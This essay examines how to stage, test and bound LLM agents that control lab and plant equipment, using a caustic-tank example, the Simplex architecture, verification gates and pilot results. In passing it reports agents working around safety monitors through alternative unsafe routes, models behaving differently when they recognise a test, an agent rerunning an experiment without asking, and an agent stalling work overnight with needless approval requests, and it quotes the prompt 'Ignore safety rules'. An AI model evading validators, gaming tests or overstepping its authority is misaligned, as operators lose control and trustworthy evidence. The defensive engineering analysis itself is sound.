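| Thermostats in a chain of offices | Hundreds | Within hours | Cheap: reset the temperature |
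| Laboratory robots handling spare samples | Perhaps a dozen | Within a day | Cheap: repeat the run |
| A microscope | One or a few | Within minutes, if the image is poor | Cheap, unless the scan damages the sample |
| Robotaxis | Thousands | At once, or after weeks if the situation is rare | Impossible after an injury |
| One caustic tank | One | Within minutes for an overfill, later for corrosion | Slow and hazardous |
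| A reactor that generates heat | One or a few | Possibly only in an upset | Impossible after an explosion |

The number of units matters most when faults are rare. Suppose version 5 gets one transfer in 100 wrong. Engineers would have to watch 299 transfers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. A busy website handles that many requests in seconds. The 10 trial tanks, at three transfers a day each, would take 10 days. A plant with a single tank would need about five and a half years if it gave version 5 only 5% of its transfers. Giving version 5 every transfer would cut this to 100 days, but engineers could then only compare results before and after the change, which Google warns against.

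Some faults also take longer to appear than any reasonable trial lasts. The Flixborough bypass ran for two months before it ruptured, so it would have passed a 30-day canary test. Connected equipment can also distort the comparison between versions. If both versions draw caustic from the same storage tank, an oversized order from version 5 may leave version 4 short, and the monitoring software would wrongly record the failure against version 4.

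A more basic problem with applying Google's arithmetic to a plant is that it allows a certain amount of failure, so a 1% failure rate for a short time may be acceptable. Google notes that the calculation does not cover incidents such as data leaks, where a single event can do lasting damage. A caustic spill is much more like a data leak than a failed web request.

The advice to keep changes small still applies to a plant with one tank. A fault is easier to trace if operators change the prompt one month and the model the next, whether or not a review board approves each change.

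Automatic rollback is much less useful there because it can be too slow. Suppose a new version sends the caustic order twice, so the pump keeps running when the tank reaches 450 litres. Without the level switch, the tank would overflow halfway through a rollback that started at that moment and took AWS's five minutes. Restoring the old software also would not by itself stop the pump.

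## The view that independent limits at the equipment matter most

The level switch can stop a repeated caustic order before a rollback would finish, whatever caused the mistake. People who hold this third view would therefore put most of their effort into protections like the switch and worry less about which version of the agent is running.

Supporters of this view argue that engineers can verify a simple device more fully than they can verify an agent. A language model accepts almost any text, and nobody can check its response to all of it. A level switch has one input and one output, and a technician can test it in a few minutes. If the switch and its circuit work, the tank won't overflow, whatever the agent does. Unlike a canary release, the switch can protect a plant that has only one tank, starting on the first day a new version runs.

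Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". One of Sha's examples is a pump that lets patients give themselves more morphine after surgery by pressing a button. Nobody can verify that the patient will use the pump safely, so it has to be safe even if they don't.

### How the Simplex architecture works

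The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi developed to make upgrades safer. Their paper, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995), describes a plant that never installed a proven process improvement because the last attempt to edit the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

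Ordinary backup computers don't solve this problem. Suppose three computers vote on every command. If engineers upgrade one of them, the other two outvote it, however good the upgrade is. If they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, those two outvote the one still running the old software.

Simplex replaces the vote with two unequal controllers and a monitor:

1. The advanced controller runs the equipment. It performs well, but nobody has proved it safe.
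2. A simple controller stands by. Engineers have verified that it can keep the equipment safe from any state within a known region, although it may be slower or less efficient.
3. The monitor reads the state of the equipment at short intervals and calculates whether it could soon leave that region.
4. If it could, the monitor gives control to the simple controller while recovery is still possible.

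The simple controller doesn't have to do the advanced controller's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the arrangement as a separation of capability from authority, in which the learned controller proposes actions but has only conditional authority over the equipment. The monitor is harder to reuse because, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers have to design the switching rule for each use case.

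The monitor also doesn't judge whether a command is correct. Sha compares this with sorting a list, where a program can quickly check that the result is in order and use a slower, proven method if it isn't. Physical commands often have no such check, so Simplex rejects any command that might leave the equipment in a state it can't recover from and allows the rest. The Boeing 777 follows a similar principle. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, but it should keep the plane within the range that a simpler second controller, based on the older 747, can handle.

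Simplex also has a procedure for upgrades, in which the new software first runs beside the old on live data while the system monitors its output without using it. Once the output has settled, the new software takes over. In a demonstration, Sha and colleagues invited audience members to insert bugs into software that was balancing an upright pendulum. They report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it. This should appeal to release engineers, because a team can try new versions more freely if a bad one cannot put the equipment into a state from which it cannot recover.

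### When the monitor has to take over

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) turned Simplex into a programming framework for robots. It is a form of runtime assurance, which checks a system's safety while it is operating. Engineers define a set of safe states and choose the interval, Δ, between the monitor's checks. At each check, the monitor switches to the simple controller if any possible commands could bring the robot to an unsafe state within 2Δ. It looks two intervals ahead because it won't check again for one interval, and the simple controller then needs time to act.

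The same calculation works for the caustic tank, which overflows above 500 litres. Suppose a monitor checks the level every 30 seconds. Two intervals make one minute, in which the pump can add at most 20 litres, so the monitor must stop the pump if:

level + 20 > 500

That means any level above 480 litres, where the level switch is set. The switch is in effect a very small Simplex monitor, and stopping the pump serves as its simple controller.

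Desai and colleagues proved that the robot stays in the safe set if a few conditions hold, mainly that the simple controller, once in charge, can keep it there indefinitely. The proof treats the advanced controller as a black box and requires only the range of commands it can issue, which makes the method appealing for language models.

SOTER also returns control to the advanced controller once the robot is well inside the safe region. The tank has no equivalent, since stopping the pump doesn't lower the level, and industrial machines often aren't allowed to restart without a person's consent anyway.

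In tests with a drone, a fast but unsafe controller flew a course in 10 seconds on average. The safe controller took 24 seconds, and SOTER, which switches between the two, took 14. Desai and colleagues then ran 104 hours of simulated flight, in which the safe controllers took control 109 times to avoid a potential failure. The drone still crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had triggered the switch, but the computer had not run the safe controller in time. The researchers believe that an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent such crashes.

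The proof assumed that the safe controller would run on schedule, so those crashes do not contradict it, but they show that a small, proven controller can fail because of the computer it runs on. Sha lists timing among the properties that engineers must verify, along with protection of the simple part from faults in the complex software. The drone experiments also assumed accurate position readings, fixed obstacles and no wind. A level switch that relied on the same gauge as the agent would have a similar weakness, because one stuck gauge could give both a false reading.

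Cutting a drone's motors would make it fall, so SOTER's battery monitor lands the drone while it still has enough charge to descend from its greatest height. *SOTER on ROS* (2020) later brought this approach to the Robot Operating System, a widely used robot platform, and *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies it to perception, the software that interprets a machine's surroundings.

### What the safety standards say

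A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, covers three relations between AI and safety functions:

| Relation | Example at the caustic tank |
|---|---|
| AI works inside the safety function | A model watches the tank through a camera and decides when to stop the pump |
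| A conventional safety function protects equipment that AI controls | The level switch stops a pump that the agent started |
| Engineers use AI to design the safety function | A model suggests the 480-litre setting |

The third view relies on conventional protection around the AI, and TR 5469 gives this approach some support. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The text sorts AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can show that it is safe. For Class III, the hardest to assess, it identifies no known methods that would reduce risk enough inside a safety function. According to TR 5469, deep learning models are likely to fall mostly into Class II or III.

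But TR 5469 reaches the same conclusion about Class III technology that stays outside the safety function and affects it indirectly, for instance by changing how often it has to act. Existing safety standards are enough for every class only when the AI is separated well enough to have no effect on the safety function. The caustic agent arguably fails that test, because its bad orders make the switch act more often even though the agent cannot touch the switch's circuit.

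Suppose a faulty version tries to overfill the tank at every transfer, three times a day, and the switch fails one time in 100. The tank would overflow about 11 times a year. Without any other protection, limiting overflows to one in 1,000 years would require a switch that fails no more than about once in a million attempts.

Supporters of independent limits can reasonably reply that the plant should withdraw the agent the first time the switch trips. A bad version would then get only one chance to cause an overflow, with odds of one in 100. But the plant has to enforce that rule and keep operators from coming to see a trip as a normal way to end a transfer.

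Replacing an AI model can greatly change how often the limits around it have to block an action. In *ROSClaw*, Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026) connected four models to the same robots through software that blocked excessive speeds and unapproved commands. Under identical limits, some models proposed forbidden actions up to 4.8 times as often as others. Some of the prompts deliberately invited this, such as "Ignore safety rules", so the figure doesn't predict how models would behave in a plant.

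A successor to TR 5469 was still in draft in 2026. ISO/IEC closed its original single-document project, TS 22440, in May 2024 and has since divided the work into requirements, guidance and examples. The comment period for a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record. In its project notice *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN says the requirements part keeps the same three relations and is meant for use alongside existing safety standards. Until the series is finished, engineers have TR 5469's descriptions of methods but no agreed requirements from this project.

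### Where to put the limits

A limit in the agent's prompt is only an instruction, which the model may misread. Du and colleagues, drawing on work at the Advanced Photon Source, advise against relying on the agent to enforce physical safety boundaries. They would treat the agent as a "fallible operator" and put limits on travel, speed and exposure in the equipment's firmware or control layer wherever possible. Where that isn't possible, fixed code in the agent's tools should reject any request outside the limits before it reaches the hardware.

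They also recommend a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. By default, the gateway lets the agent read selected values but change nothing. Staff then open only the channels that a particular job needs. Neither a change to the agent's code nor a script that opens its own connection can remove this restriction. At the caustic tank, a gateway could let the agent set a transfer volume for one pump and block its access to all others.

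The Model Hardware Standard, a driver format that some laboratories are testing, places limits in the software for each device. As Anthropic describes it, a driver offers basic commands to read a value, such as a temperature, or write one. Users add in ordinary language any facts missing from the code, such as a robot arm's weight. The driver then generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the system enforces. A driver for the caustic pump might let an agent read the flow and set a volume of up to 300 litres.

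Limits enforced in the driver are especially useful when an agent combines commands in a script, as Claude did to align a laser, because the model no longer checks each step.

The standard makes limits easier to find and reuse, but a driver isn't automatically an independent safety layer. Someone has to supply correct information about the device, and an agent may interview them to collect it. If the agent could also edit the driver, it could remove its own limits. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) points out that the announcement gives no details about authentication, permissions, driver integrity or audit logs. Anthropic is still developing safety evaluations with its partners.

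*PhyAgentOS* (2026), a software platform for robot agents, uses several layers of protection. It checks each command for problems such as impossible values, excessive speed and movement outside the permitted workspace, but treats the robot's built-in safeguards as the final authority. A plant could likewise keep the level switch even if the driver and the local controller both limit the volume.

### Mistakes the level switch doesn't catch

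The switch prevents a spill after a repeated order, but the tank still receives 330 litres of caustic instead of 300. The extra 30 litres may be harmless in a storage tank, but in a batch that needs a precise dose, it could ruin the product or make the liquid dangerously alkaline for the next step. Several other mistakes never trigger the switch.

| Agent's mistake | What the level switch does | Another limit that could help |
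|---|---|---|
| Repeats the 300-litre order | Stops the pump at 480 litres, 30 above the target | The local controller accepts one transfer per batch |
| Orders 300 litres when the recipe needs 200 | Nothing, because the level reaches only 450 | The controller checks the volume against the recipe |
| Sends caustic to an acid tank with room to spare | Nothing | A valve interlock blocks that route |
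| Opens the drain, then starts the transfer | Nothing, because the level may never reach 480 | The pump cannot start unless the drain is shut |
| Starts and stops the pump every few seconds | Nothing | The controller caps the number of starts per hour |

Opening the drain and starting the pump are both ordinary commands that do harm only in combination, so a limit that checks commands one at a time would allow both. Du and colleagues recommend blocking forbidden combinations of equipment states and limiting how quickly an agent can send commands. They also prefer to give agents complete procedures as tools. An agent with a single "transfer caustic" tool could choose the volume, while fixed code would check the drain and operate the valves in the right order.

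Simplex is a more general solution because its monitor checks the state that commands would produce, not each command separately. But the monitor relies on what its sensors measure. If no sensor detects acid in a tank, the monitor cannot predict that adding caustic would release heat. The limits in ROSClaw have a similar gap. A robot can obey its speed limit and still drive into a person, so Cardenas and colleagues offer an optional distance sensor that blocks forward motion near obstacles. They warn that their limits are not formal safety certificates and that collision avoidance needs further layers of protection.

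A limit may also cover only one route to the equipment. Du and colleagues describe a control queue that runs one operation at a time and therefore refuses an agent's command to move a device during a scan. The queue cannot detect an operator moving a motor by hand or a second program sending commands directly. They suggest placing a shared lock as close to the instrument as possible and requiring every person and program to use it.

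Engineers can keep adding limits as they identify new hazards, and for a narrow job this may be enough. But each new limit makes the protection more complicated. Five independent interlocks are easy to test, but hundreds of rules that depend on the recipe, the valves and the contents of every tank would form a complex program, and the original argument for trusting the protection would no longer apply.

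### Limits need review too

A limit can be wrong from the start or become wrong when something else changes. If a new tool lets the agent run a second identical pump into the same tank, the one-minute margin between the switch's setting and an overflow falls to 30 seconds. If the switch is wired to stop only the first pump, it won't prevent the overflow.

At Flixborough, for example, the new bypass would probably have failed before the relief valve opened, even with the valve working perfectly.

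Very strict limits also cause problems. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict an AI system so much that it merely imitates the limiter, which removes the reason for using AI. At the tank, a switch set at 440 litres would interrupt every correct transfer to 450. Operators might then raise the setting without a proper review, or bypass the switch to get their work done.

A plant with independent limits still needs change control. Supporters can fairly argue that the limits make changes easier to manage, because reviewers can calculate the effect of moving a level switch from 480 to 490 litres, and such settings should change far less often than prompts. The plant could then allow quicker updates to the agent where the limits cover the serious hazards, as long as the agent cannot change the settings.

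## What can be verified before an agent is switched on

Independent limits can cap the damage from a bad order, but operators still need to know how often a new version of the agent is likely to send one. Engineers can partly estimate this before the agent controls the pump by testing it under conditions increasingly close to those of the real plant. After each kind of test, they can place a verification gate, a point that an agent version may not pass until a named person has accepted the specified evidence.

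### The sequence of gates

Testing starts offline, where the agent answers recorded or invented requests with no connection to any equipment. In simulation, it then controls a computer model of the tank. A hardware-in-the-loop test uses a real local controller, which runs its normal program while a computer simulates the tank's sensor signals. In shadow running, the agent reads live plant data and proposes commands, which software records but never sends. Next, the agent advises an operator, who decides whether to act. Finally, it controls a few real transfers under tight limits while somebody watches.

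The table suggests what each gate could do for the caustic agent.

| Gate | A fault it can reveal | A fault it can miss | Evidence for passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | The agent reads "top up to 300 litres" as "add 300 litres" | It repeats an order because the level is slow to rise | No dangerous order in a fixed set of requests, each repeated several times |
| Simulation | It keeps pumping when the level gauge sticks | The real pump runs 10% faster than the simulated one | Safe and complete transfers over the whole permitted range, with and without faults |
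| Hardware in the loop | A driver takes 300 as US gallons | Foam or corrosion that the simulated signals leave out | The controller reaches the expected state after every induced fault |
| Shadow running | It misreads live data that the test data did not resemble | The effects its own orders would have had | An explanation for every serious disagreement with the operators |
| Advice to an operator | Operators misunderstand its wording | Errors that operators correct without reporting them | Operators reject wrong recommendations that engineers have planted |
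| Limited control | Real caustic behaves differently from the model | Rare faults, and anything outside the limits | An agreed number of transfers with no unexplained intervention |

The pre-startup safety review belongs just before limited control, when the agent first moves real caustic.

### What language models have done in simulated plants

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) presents a framework that checks each action a language model proposes. A simulator predicts the result and a validator compares it with a set of rules. If the action breaks a rule, the framework prompts the model again with a description of the problem.

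Their first experiment was close to an offline test. Each model received a map of operating states and the permitted moves between them, and had to find a route from a faulty state to the normal one. The researchers generated 20 random maps for each of ten sizes, or 200 in total, although their abstract gives the total as 180. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini always found a valid route within five retries. On the first attempt, GPT-4o failed on up to 20% of the maps of a given size and GPT-4o-mini on up to 30%. A small Llama model found a valid route through only 30% of the largest maps, even with retries. Retries often produced a route the checker had already rejected, despite an instruction to avoid it.

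In the second experiment, the controller had to keep the average temperature of two small laboratory heaters at a target while a fan cooled one of them. Vyas and Mercangöz compared the language model with a conventional controller on the real heaters and in a simulation.

| | Simulated heaters | Real heaters |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, conventional controller | 0.21 degrees | 0.76 degrees |
| Average error, GPT-3.5 | 0.62 degrees | 1.03 degrees |
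| Average time for a decision by the language model | 12 seconds | 34 seconds |

Both controllers did worse on the real heaters, so a pass mark set in simulation would have been too high for either. Decision times differed because the simulation paused while the model computed its answer, but the real heaters kept running. By the time the model had revised a proposal, the temperatures no longer matched its predictions, which led to more retries.

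A caustic pump keeps running while the agent decides what to do. It would add about 11 litres in 34 seconds and about 24 litres in 73 seconds, the longest time a decision took on the real heaters. Engineers can easily detect this problem by running the simulated tank in real time.

The heater experiment also shows that a validator may not block every action that fails its checks. In the framework's general design, a cautious fallback or a person takes over when the retries run out, but the software in the heater test applied the best action available at that point, even if it had not passed. Plant operators should find out which of these their own validator does.

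The group's later design, described in *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), gives the validator more power. An agent helps a plant recover from faults, but no command reaches the plant unless it has passed checks against interlocks, operating limits and a simulation of the outcome. If the agent finds no acceptable plan in time, a safety system takes over.

The researchers tested the design on two simulated plants, a four-tank mixing unit and a chemical reactor, using two inexpensive OpenAI models. They ran each fault ten times with each model. The table shows how many runs succeeded, both in total and for the faults on which the models' results differed.

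| Test | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit, all runs | 60 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
| Mixing unit, weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing unit, faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Reactor, all runs | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Reactor, cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Reactor, fouling that reduces cooling | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The mixing-unit totals appear to include ten runs without a fault, because the five faults account for only 50 runs. In the reactor tests, a run counted as a failure if the agent used up its retries and the fallback took over, even when the plant stayed in operation. The scores therefore measure how well the agent did its job, and a failed run was not necessarily dangerous.

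In the mixing unit, GPT-4o-mini switched on every pump and valve it needed to, and its only command errors were switching on extra ones. With the weakened pump, 71 of its 184 activations were wrong because it kept switching on the main pump when the plan specified the bypass. A test that checked only for the required activations would have passed it. A test of the caustic agent should also fail any version that opens a valve it wasn't asked to open.

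Retries corrected occasional mistakes but not a basic misunderstanding. They failed in all six reactor runs in which GPT-4o-mini first proposed an unsuitable response to the stuck cooling valve. More retries would probably have added delay without improving the agent.

The study supports using simulation to filter out bad plans, but Vyas and colleagues acknowledge limits. Other software had already identified the fault for the agent. The simulator can test responses only to faults that somebody has modelled, so a passing score doesn't show how the agent would handle any others. Sensor noise or a mismatch between the model and the plant would require more cautious checks.

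### Why blocking bad actions is not enough

Showing that a validator rejects most unsafe commands may not be enough to justify passing a gate. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safe behaviour. In one study of agents that carry out transactions with software tools, monitoring software stopped 94% of the unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, and in most settings they finished fewer than one task in 20 correctly and without breaking a safety rule.

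The caustic agent could do the same. If software rejected an order for 400 litres because the cap is 300, the agent might place two orders of 200 litres instead. Each is within the cap, but together they would take the tank from 150 litres to 550, and only the level switch would prevent an overflow.

The review therefore uses a stricter measure, the safe success rate: the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule. An agent scores poorly if it does nothing or if it gets around the rules. A plant should use this measure at its approval gates and report the number of blocked commands separately.

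The 94% result comes from a single study of software transactions, and Dantas and colleagues call for independent replication. They rate seven of their nine main findings at the lowest level of certainty. Blocking can still be worthwhile. In a study of household agents, monitoring during operation reduced unsafe actions by 65%. But neither figure predicts how well a validator would work at a chemical plant.

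Someone also has to define "safe" for the validator. On one benchmark in the review, language models correctly translated only 25% to 34% of written descriptions into a formal language for planning problems. If a plant uses a model to turn its operating procedures into rules for a validator, an engineer needs to check the rules against the procedures, because the agent may otherwise be tested against the wrong requirements and pass.

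### Tests with the plant's own equipment and staff

Hardware-in-the-loop testing covers software that a simulation often leaves out, such as the device driver, the network and the local controller's program. It also lets engineers introduce faults safely. They could cut the link nine minutes into a simulated transfer and check that the controller stops the pump and that the agent does not order another 300 litres when the link returns. They could also delay a reply, freeze the level signal or restart the harness halfway through. Engineers need to write down the expected result of each test beforehand, because it is easy to decide afterwards that whatever happened was acceptable.

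Shadow running adds real requests and real data. It works well with a read-only gateway, because then even a faulty harness can't send an order. But the operator, not the agent, determines what happens next. If the agent proposes to stop the transfer at 200 litres and the operator continues to 300, nobody learns what the agent would have done with the tank left at 200.

Agreement with operators is also an imperfect measure of an agent. An agent can match them on every routine transfer and differ only on a critical one, and when they differ, the agent may be right. An engineer therefore has to examine each serious disagreement.

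At the next gate, the agent's advice starts to influence the plant. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that language models might begin as advisers in non-critical roles before they control anything directly. One laboratory at the University of Washington already works this way, according to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a critical essay on recent pilots. An agent watches a reaction that copies DNA and asks the researcher whether to stop. If the researcher agrees, the agent halts the reaction and cools the sample to 4 °C.

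According to the essay, people who have to approve every routine step may start approving by reflex. A plant can test for this by mixing deliberately wrong recommendations in with the real ones and having software block any that an operator accepts. If operators accept most of these errors, their approval provides little protection, and the agent's good record at this gate is weaker evidence than it seems.

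Limited control is the first test in which the agent's own orders move liquid. The plant might begin with water, then allow small doses of caustic during the day shift. This can reveal leaks, slow valves and misleading gauges that no earlier gate included. It can reveal little about night shifts, large transfers or unusual conditions, because the limits exclude them.

### How many clean transfers are enough?

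Suppose a version has the same chance, p, of getting each transfer wrong, and that one transfer has no influence on another. The chance of completing n transfers without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, engineers set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the upper limit on the rate p at 95% confidence is about 3/n. The true rate could be much lower.

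| Clean transfers in a row | Upper limit on the failure rate | Time needed at ten transfers a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1 day |
| 60 | 5% | 6 days |
| 300 | 1% | 30 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 8 years |

By this arithmetic, ten successful runs on one simulated fault are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%. The difference between eight and nine successes with the fouled reactor is no reason to prefer either model.

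If one of the 300 transfers goes wrong, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%. The plant would then need about 475 transfers in total, with no further mistakes, to bring the limit back to 1%.

Whether 1% is good enough depends on the other protection. Suppose the mistake is always an order large enough to overfill the tank, and the level switch fails one time in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, the tank would overflow once in 10,000 transfers, or about once every nine years at three transfers a day. Reducing that to once in 90 years by testing alone would take 3,000 error-free transfers, or nearly three years' work for this tank. A switch that fails only one time in 1,000 would achieve the same reduction with no further testing. For overfilling, at least, this supports putting effort into independent limits. A better switch would not reduce the risk from the wrong-tank error, which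 the switch doesn't catch.

The calculation also assumes that the transfers are independent and resemble future work, and several things can break that assumption:

- **Similar conditions.** Three hundred transfers of the same amount into the same tank may amount to one test repeated 300 times.
- **Shared causes.** A stuck gauge can spoil every transfer until somebody repairs it, so failures may arrive in clusters after a long clean record.
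- **Memory.** An agent that saves notes can carry a mistake from one transfer to the next.
- **Changes during the test.** If a vendor updates a hosted model after 200 transfers, the plant has evidence on two versions and not enough on either.
- **Selection.** Operators may give the agent the easy jobs and keep the awkward ones.

Models may also act differently when they interpret a situation as a test. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that newer Claude models attacked less in replays of a cybersecurity scenario, and that their output more often included statements that they were being tested.

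A few computers could simulate 30,000 transfers in a day, avoiding the eight-year wait, but every run would share the simulator's errors. If the simulated caustic never foams, 30,000 successful transfers provide no evidence about how the agent handles foam. The runs would measure how often the agent fails in that simulation, which is useful for comparing versions and finding faults that the simulator can reproduce.

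Testing one version after another until one passes can also make a pass misleading. A version that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 transfers without a mistake. If developers test 14 such versions, there is about a 50% chance that at least one passes by luck. Developers need to run new tests on the version they choose and record how many versions they rejected.

### Testing a script that the agent wrote

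A plant can avoid some of these problems by having the agent write a program, testing that program, and then using it in routine operation without the agent. QuEra's laser controller is the best-documented example. Vibration or a change in temperature can knock a laser off its required frequency, and the laser may then settle at a wrong frequency that looks stable. An expert needs five to ten minutes to correct it.

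QuEra had already written a recovery script by hand, which followed a fixed sequence of steps. It worked about 58% of the time and took around 150 seconds, according to *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the pilots by the software company noze. Claude rewrote the script as a decision tree that reads the instruments first and adjusts only what needs adjusting. Four fresh copies of the model took turns proposing an improvement, coding it, running it on the live laser and reading the log, repeating this hundreds of times overnight. By morning, the script succeeded in 96% of its development runs.

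In the final test, the script ran without the agent. QuEra's engineers disturbed the laser in seven ways, 100 times each, and gave the script no information about the cause. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) reports 695 recoveries in 700 trials. Recovery took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds when the laser had stayed near its wavelength and roughly 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest faults. The script counted a recovery as a success only if a separate wavelength reference confirmed it. It correctly reported all five failures.

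If the trials were independent, five misses in 700 would put the true miss rate below about 1.5% at 95% confidence. But QuEra traced all five to one condition of the test rig, so the rate could be higher on a machine where that condition is common and close to zero where it never occurs. The script never falsely reported success, which is arguably more valuable, because a person can deal with a failure that the script reports. Under the same assumption of independence, false reports of success should occur in fewer than about 0.4% of trials.

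The laser also jumped to a wrong frequency on its own 43 times during the pilot, and the system recovered every time. These events resemble normal operation more closely than the induced faults do, but 43 successes alone do not rule out a true failure rate of nearly 7%. The tests took place on a dedicated rig in a busy laboratory, and QuEra had not yet moved the controller to its live machines when it published the results in August 2026.

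A fixed script is easier to verify than the agent that wrote it, because engineers can read and test every branch and expect the same readings to produce the same commands next month. QuEra (2026) emphasises that its engineers reviewed every step and decided what counted as proof. A vendor's model update cannot alter the script, so the test results remain valid until somebody changes the script or the equipment.

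A script is less flexible than an agent because it can handle only the situations its branches cover, however many situations the agent explored during development. QuEra's result is evidence about the script and doesn't show how well Claude would control a laser directly. In the same pilot, a laser specialist had to correct Claude more than once, and Claude could not diagnose hardware faults. It also stopped to ask for approval before actions it considered slightly risky, which left some experiments waiting all night.

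For the caustic tank, an agent could write a transfer script that checks the drain, reads two level gauges, runs the pump and confirms the final level. Once the script had passed its gates, the agent would choose only the tank and the volume. Alternatively, an operator could choose them, and the agent would have no role in routine transfers. This arrangement is probably better for a job that a plant repeats three times a day, but it is less suitable for work that changes every time, such as finding out why a new sample behaves oddly.

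In QuEra's tuning experiment, in which the agent still takes part, Claude adjusted 12 settings to reduce the laser's noise. The company then compared Claude's settings with a specialist's, using an instrument that had played no part in the tuning. The two were equally good across most of the range, but the specialist's settings had left a hidden source of noise that Claude's removed. Using a separate instrument let the company rule out that Claude had merely improved the reading it was optimising. A plant could similarly check a transfer by weighing the tank rather than relying on the flow meter that the agent uses.

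### Faults that only physical tests revealed

Genentech, whose protein samples had foamed, asked Claude to find good pipetting speeds for water and a protein solution. Claude arrived at about 140 microlitres a second for water and 10 for the protein solution, which the company's experts considered reasonable. Claude also recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip or detect liquid.

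Bubbles in the protein solution led to a different kind of error. According to noze, Claude tried again in the same well with new settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Researchers had to tell it to move to a clean well and mix less. Claude did so for the rest of the run, and the team saved the lesson for later use.

Retrying is a sensible response to many software errors, so an offline test might have scored Claude's answer as correct. A simulator that didn't model bubbles would have shown the retry succeeding. Shadow running would have recorded the proposal but not the extra foam. Nor could anyone have predicted the failure from the agent's good record with pipette tips. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's physical reasoning is limited and still requires expert oversight, and attributes the limits to Claude having learned about the physical world through text and images.

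Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University introduced six faults into a system with a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras. They removed a plate, rotated a plate, made the plate reader busy, disconnected a camera, made a device unreachable and activated the emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved.

Fault injection is the right kind of test for a gate, and engineers have long used it on conventional controls. Research published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, examined it as a way to estimate how well digital control systems at power plants detect and handle faults. But six successes are a small sample. Even if the six faults were chosen at random, the system could still miss up to 39% of all possible faults. The six were also all present at the start. A plate that slips while the arm is carrying it is harder to handle, because the system can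 no longer respond by refusing to move.

The Carnegie Mellon agent later judged its first experiment too poor to use. It discarded the plate, halved the highest concentration and ran the experiment again without asking anyone. The researchers had designed it to make such decisions, and the second result was good. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* objects that the published account doesn't explain who set the limits of this authority, such as how many plates the agent could use. The essay recommends testing rejected commands, conflicting actions, out-of-date readings and withdrawn permissions, and reporting each result separately. An agent that discards a bad batch at the caustic tank and starts another may stay within every equipment limit and still make a decision that belongs to the operator.

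### What a gate can certify

Engineers can certify some parts of the system with high confidence because there are few enough cases to check directly. They can show that the gateway rejects orders for any pump not on its list, that the level switch stops the pump at 480 litres on the day of the test, and that a short script follows the right branch for each combination of readings.

The agent's choice of orders needs a narrower claim. After 300 clean transfers in limited control, the person in charge of the gate could sign a statement like this:

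> Version 5 uses the model, prompt, tools, limits and driver listed here. Over 100 days it completed 300 transfers of 20 to 100 litres into tank 2, with no wrong orders. If future transfers are similar to these and independent of each other, its failure rate is below 1% at 95% confidence. The test did not cover other tanks, larger volumes or a faulty level gauge. This approval ends when any listed part changes.

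The statement would give the plant's change reviewers a definite entry for the "technical basis" field on their form. It would also support the release engineers' argument that some things can be learned only from operation, because the signatory has accepted a possible failure rate of 1% without knowing the actual rate. If 1% is too high for a full 300-litre transfer, the plant can keep the volume limit, add protection or replace the agent with a tested script.

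Approval is hardest to maintain for a hosted model, because the vendor might change the model without telling the plant. Engineers could repeat a short set of offline tests every morning and compare the answers with those on file. The answers may vary a little from day to day, but a new kind of mistake would be a good reason to suspend the approval before that day's first transfer.

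## How updates should be staged by consequence

A version that has passed its gates still has an unknown failure rate, so the plant has to decide how much work to give it at first. Release engineers would limit its share of the work, and process-safety engineers would ask who has approved each step. A plant can do both, and be stricter where a mistake could cause more damage. Changing a flow rate slightly would then need less caution than starting a transfer, even if the same model handles both tasks.

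Such a release proceeds in stages. For each stage, the plant specifies which equipment the new version may use, which commands it may issue and for how long, and writes down the conditions for starting the next stage.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to the Windows computers it protected, causing crashes and a global outage. The file contained rules for recognising a type of attack, not program code.

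CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch that dated from February. A new rule format had 21 input fields, but the software on each computer supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed, because the test rules and the early live ones accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never looked for a value there. A rule in the July file did require a value, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing input.

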